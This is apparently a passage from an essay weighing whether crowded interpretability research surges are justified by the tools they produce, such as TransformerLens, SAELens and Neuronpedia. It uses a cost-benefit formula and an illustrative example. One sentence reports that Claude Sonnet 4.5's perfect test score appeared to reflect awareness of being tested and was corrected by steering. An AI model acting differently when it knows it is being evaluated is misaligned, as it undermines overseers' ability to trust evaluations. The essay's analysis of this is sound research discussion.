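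Common standards also need several groups to take part. *SAEBench* has 15 authors, according to ML Anthology's *Chanin, David*. They include Lin, three of the four SAELens maintainers and two of the three developers of dictionary_learning, so the benchmark had the support of people who had built competing software. A benchmark from only one of those groups might have seemed meant to promote its own tools.

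But crowding also creates some of the disagreements that standards have to resolve, such as conflicting conventions for SAEs. According to SourcePulse, dictionary_learning could convert only one type of SAE from SAELens.

### Keeping a tool alive

A crowded field doesn't ensure that anyone will maintain a particular tool. Contributors to sparse_autoencoder proposed 120 changes, more than three quarters of which came from the project's own collaborators. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / ai-safety-foundation / sparse_autoencoder issue stats* show no proposed changes in the most recent year covered. The library started early in a popular area but still lost its developers' attention, as Transformer Debugger did.

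TransformerLens lasted because individuals took responsibility for it, the two most recent of whom came from outside interpretability. Its many users made the work seem worth doing. When Nanda paid for Meyer's first two months, he wrote on Manifund that shared tools help people outside big organisations, and that he had often heard complaints about the problem Meyer was going to solve. A library with only a handful of users would have drawn fewer complaints and might not have attracted a donor.

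No stage of building these tools required most of the field to work on the same method. The tools' founders needed time and sometimes hardware. Getting bug reports and settling on common formats took perhaps a hundred active users spread over several groups. The claim that only a dense community could have produced these tools is therefore too strong.

### What the argument requires

A surge can still be worthwhile for its tools even if a smaller community could have built them. To show that it was, a defender has to establish all of the following:

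1. The surge made the tool arrive sooner, or made it better.
2. Researchers with other aims went on to use it.
3. The tool saved them work compared with whatever they would have used instead.
4. The work saved was worth more than the research that people gave up to join the surge.

There is good evidence of later use for TransformerLens and Neuronpedia, some for Gemma Scope's transcoders, and almost none for SAELens. The savings were real but often modest. The argument is weakest on timing and on what research was given up, because judging either means guessing what people would have done otherwise.

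Let $D$ be the number of years by which the surge brought the tool forward. Let $N$ be the number of researchers outside the surge who use it, and $s$ the share of their working time that it saves. The surge takes up $L$ person-years, and its own findings are worth a fraction $r$ of what those people would have found by working on other things. Its tools make up the difference if

$$D\,N\,s + Q > (1-r)\,L$$

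The left side is the research time saved, plus $Q$ for any lasting advantage over the tool that would have come along later. The right side is the net loss of research. $N$ excludes people who used the tool as part of the surge, because the time they saved is already reflected in the surge's findings. If $r$ is 1 or more, the surge was worthwhile without any tools, so the argument from tools matters only when the research was somewhat disappointing.

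### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 researchers spend 18 months on a new method, which makes $L$ 150 person-years. Their findings turn out to be worth 80% of what they would otherwise have produced, so the loss is 30 person-years. Afterwards, 200 people working on other methods use a library from the surge, and it saves each of them 5% of their time. That comes to 10 person-years a year. Leave $Q$ at zero. The result then depends on how long these people would have waited for a similar library:

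| Assumed delay without the surge | Person-years saved | Person-years lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 30 | −25 |
| 14 months | 11.7 | 30 | −18.3 |
| 3 years | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 years | 50 | 30 | +20 |

The 14-month row uses the actual time between the creation of TransformerLens's repository and that of NNsight's, which Ecosyste.ms dates to 20 October 2023. This is only a rough guide to the delay. Without TransformerLens, someone else might have released a similar library sooner, or NNsight's developers might have started later because fewer people would have been doing such experiments. It is also unclear whether TransformerLens needed a surge, since Nanda started it so early.

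The value of the surge's own findings matters just as much. If they are worth 95% of the alternative, the loss falls to 7.5 person-years and the break-even delay drops from three years to nine months. Google DeepMind's view that the field had overinvested in SAEs implies that $r$ was below 1 for that surge, but its team didn't estimate how far below.

The example also treats the surge as all or nothing, which makes it look more worthwhile than it is. Two or three people write most of a library, and the hundredth person to join the surge hardly affects when the library appears. If only 50 people had joined, the loss would have been about half as large, and the library would probably have arrived at nearly the same time. The tools are therefore a much better reason for some people to work on a method than for most of the field to do so.

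### Research that follows the tools

A popular tool can also narrow research after the surge ends, by drawing researchers towards the models and questions it makes convenient. In April 2026, Neuronpedia's instructions for running its software locally, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, included ready-made settings for GPT-2 small, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, all of which had SAEs available. For any other model, users had to write their own settings and either use the model's name from TransformerLens's list or find a way around the list.

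Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey found that most recent interpretability papers studied fairly weak models when much stronger ones were available. Sharkey and colleagues list studying a wider range of models as one of the field's open problems. Both are consistent with lock-in, but small models are also cheaper and faster to run. A student with one GPU might choose Gemma 2 2B even if the tools supported other models equally well.

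TransformerLens 3.0 offers a way to test whether software or hardware limited the range of models researchers studied, because it greatly increased the number of supported models without changing the hardware researchers had. If software was the main limit, papers that use the library should start to cover a noticeably wider range of small models. If hardware was the main limit, the range should change much less. Missing SAEs would complicate the test, since a model can load in TransformerLens and still have none.

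Researchers have good reason to share models, because it makes their results comparable. When two groups disagree about GPT-2 small, they can rule out a difference between models and look for one in their methods. Cammarata's claim about GPT-2 XL's neurons is easier to assess because it concerns the same model as the earlier estimate. But comparability is most useful for testing methods, and a handful of shared models would be enough to provide it. It gives little reason to expect a finding about GPT-2 small to hold for a current AI agent.

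Google DeepMind's team doesn't consider tiny language models such as GPT-2 small a good default for research, because researchers can too easily end up studying quirks that won't generalise. It thinks good projects on such models are possible, but expects a more convincing reason for them. The team does recommend attribution graphs as a standard tool for people who already have trained transcoders and can make the graphs easily. Choosing a convenient tool is sensible when it can answer the question, but becomes a problem when researchers choose their questions to suit the tool.

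Even a little lock-in affects the calculation. If the library in the example saves its 200 users 5% of their time but leads them into choices that waste 1%, the net saving is 4%, or 8 person-years a year, and the break-even delay rises from 3 years to 3.75.

### Credit for people

A surge of research leaves people with experience as well as tools. Google DeepMind's team argues that interpretability researchers have acquired "valuable skills, tools, and tastes" that they can apply to other safety problems. The strengths it lists include practice at working with a model's internals, investigating one behaviour in depth and designing experiments that could prove a hypothesis wrong. Tools help with the first but are much less important for the others.

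Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested, and the code for this is short. The difficult parts were suspecting that the model's perfect score was misleading, thinking to use steering as a remedy, and checking that the vector had the intended effect. People who had spent years changing activations were well placed to do this, whichever library they had used.

Bloom's career shows how closely the tools and the field are connected. In an early profile, Bloom wrote that he had graduated from the MATS and ARENA training programmes, later ran ARENA's career development programme and was one of two people maintaining TransformerLens. He went on to SAELens, Decode Research and a government team that evaluates models by examining their internals. If that team does useful work, some credit belongs to the projects where he learned interpretability, even if the team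 never uses SAEs.

The experience people gained gives less support to the case for surges than it might seem, because working on a different method for 18 months would also have taught them to handle activations and design experiments. They might even have learned more if that method had been less crowded, since Google DeepMind's team points out that discoveries are easier to make in neglected areas. Experience counts in favour of a surge only if people learn more by working on the same thing. Shared tutorials and quick answers to questions are plausible reasons why they would. For example, Bloom learned about the bug in his ghost gradients within a day because other people were training SAEs too.

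Counting researchers' skills separately also reduces the credit due to the software. If an experienced researcher could rebuild a residual-stream hook in an afternoon, the library saved the later project an afternoon of work, and the researcher deserves most of the credit for its success. Shared tools deserve more credit when they help a beginner learning from ARENA's exercises, who may not know what to build. The same is true of dictionaries for a 27-billion-parameter model, because even an expert can't train them without enough GPUs.

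### Paying for tools directly

If tools are the main benefit of a surge, a funder can try to buy them without one. Suppose that paying for two person-years of engineering would bring the library in the example forward by the same 14 months. The net result is then

$$11.7 - 2 = +9.7$$

person-years, compared with −18.3 for the surge. In general, if direct funding takes $b$ person-years and gets the same tool to the same users equally early, it beats the surge whenever $b < (1-r)L$. Here $b$ is 2 and the surge's net cost is 30.

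The small sums involved for TransformerLens make this look realistic. After the first grant, Meyer reported on Manifund that a test version could in principle load almost 5,000 models. The final version needed more money and wasn't finished until April 2026, so the first grant paid for only part of the work. The 30 person-years lost in the example equal three decades of work by one maintainer.

Much larger grants are harder to judge. NDIF's grant pays for access to hardware that researchers without GPUs couldn't supply, however many of them volunteered. But even a well-funded service needs people who want to run experiments on large models, and an infrastructure grant doesn't directly create them.

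The main difficulty is knowing what to fund. Google DeepMind's team welcomes work on infrastructure and datasets once researchers have identified what is holding them back. Meyer's project met that condition, given the complaints about missing models. Funders could apply the same rule more widely. They could pay for maintenance when several unconnected groups depend on a library, and for trained weights when many groups would otherwise train their own. Funding would also need to last longer than two months at a time, or maintainers will keep having to look for other work.

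This approach works less well for tools whose users don't exist yet. In summer 2023, a cautious funder might have paid Lin to improve a game about neurons, since nobody could have specified a site for browsing SAEs or attribution graphs. Lin learned what to build by talking to researchers who had begun using new methods. Researchers can't explain what tools they need until they have tried a method, so a funder would do better to support a flexible engineer and a few groups trying a new method than to wait until many researchers use it.
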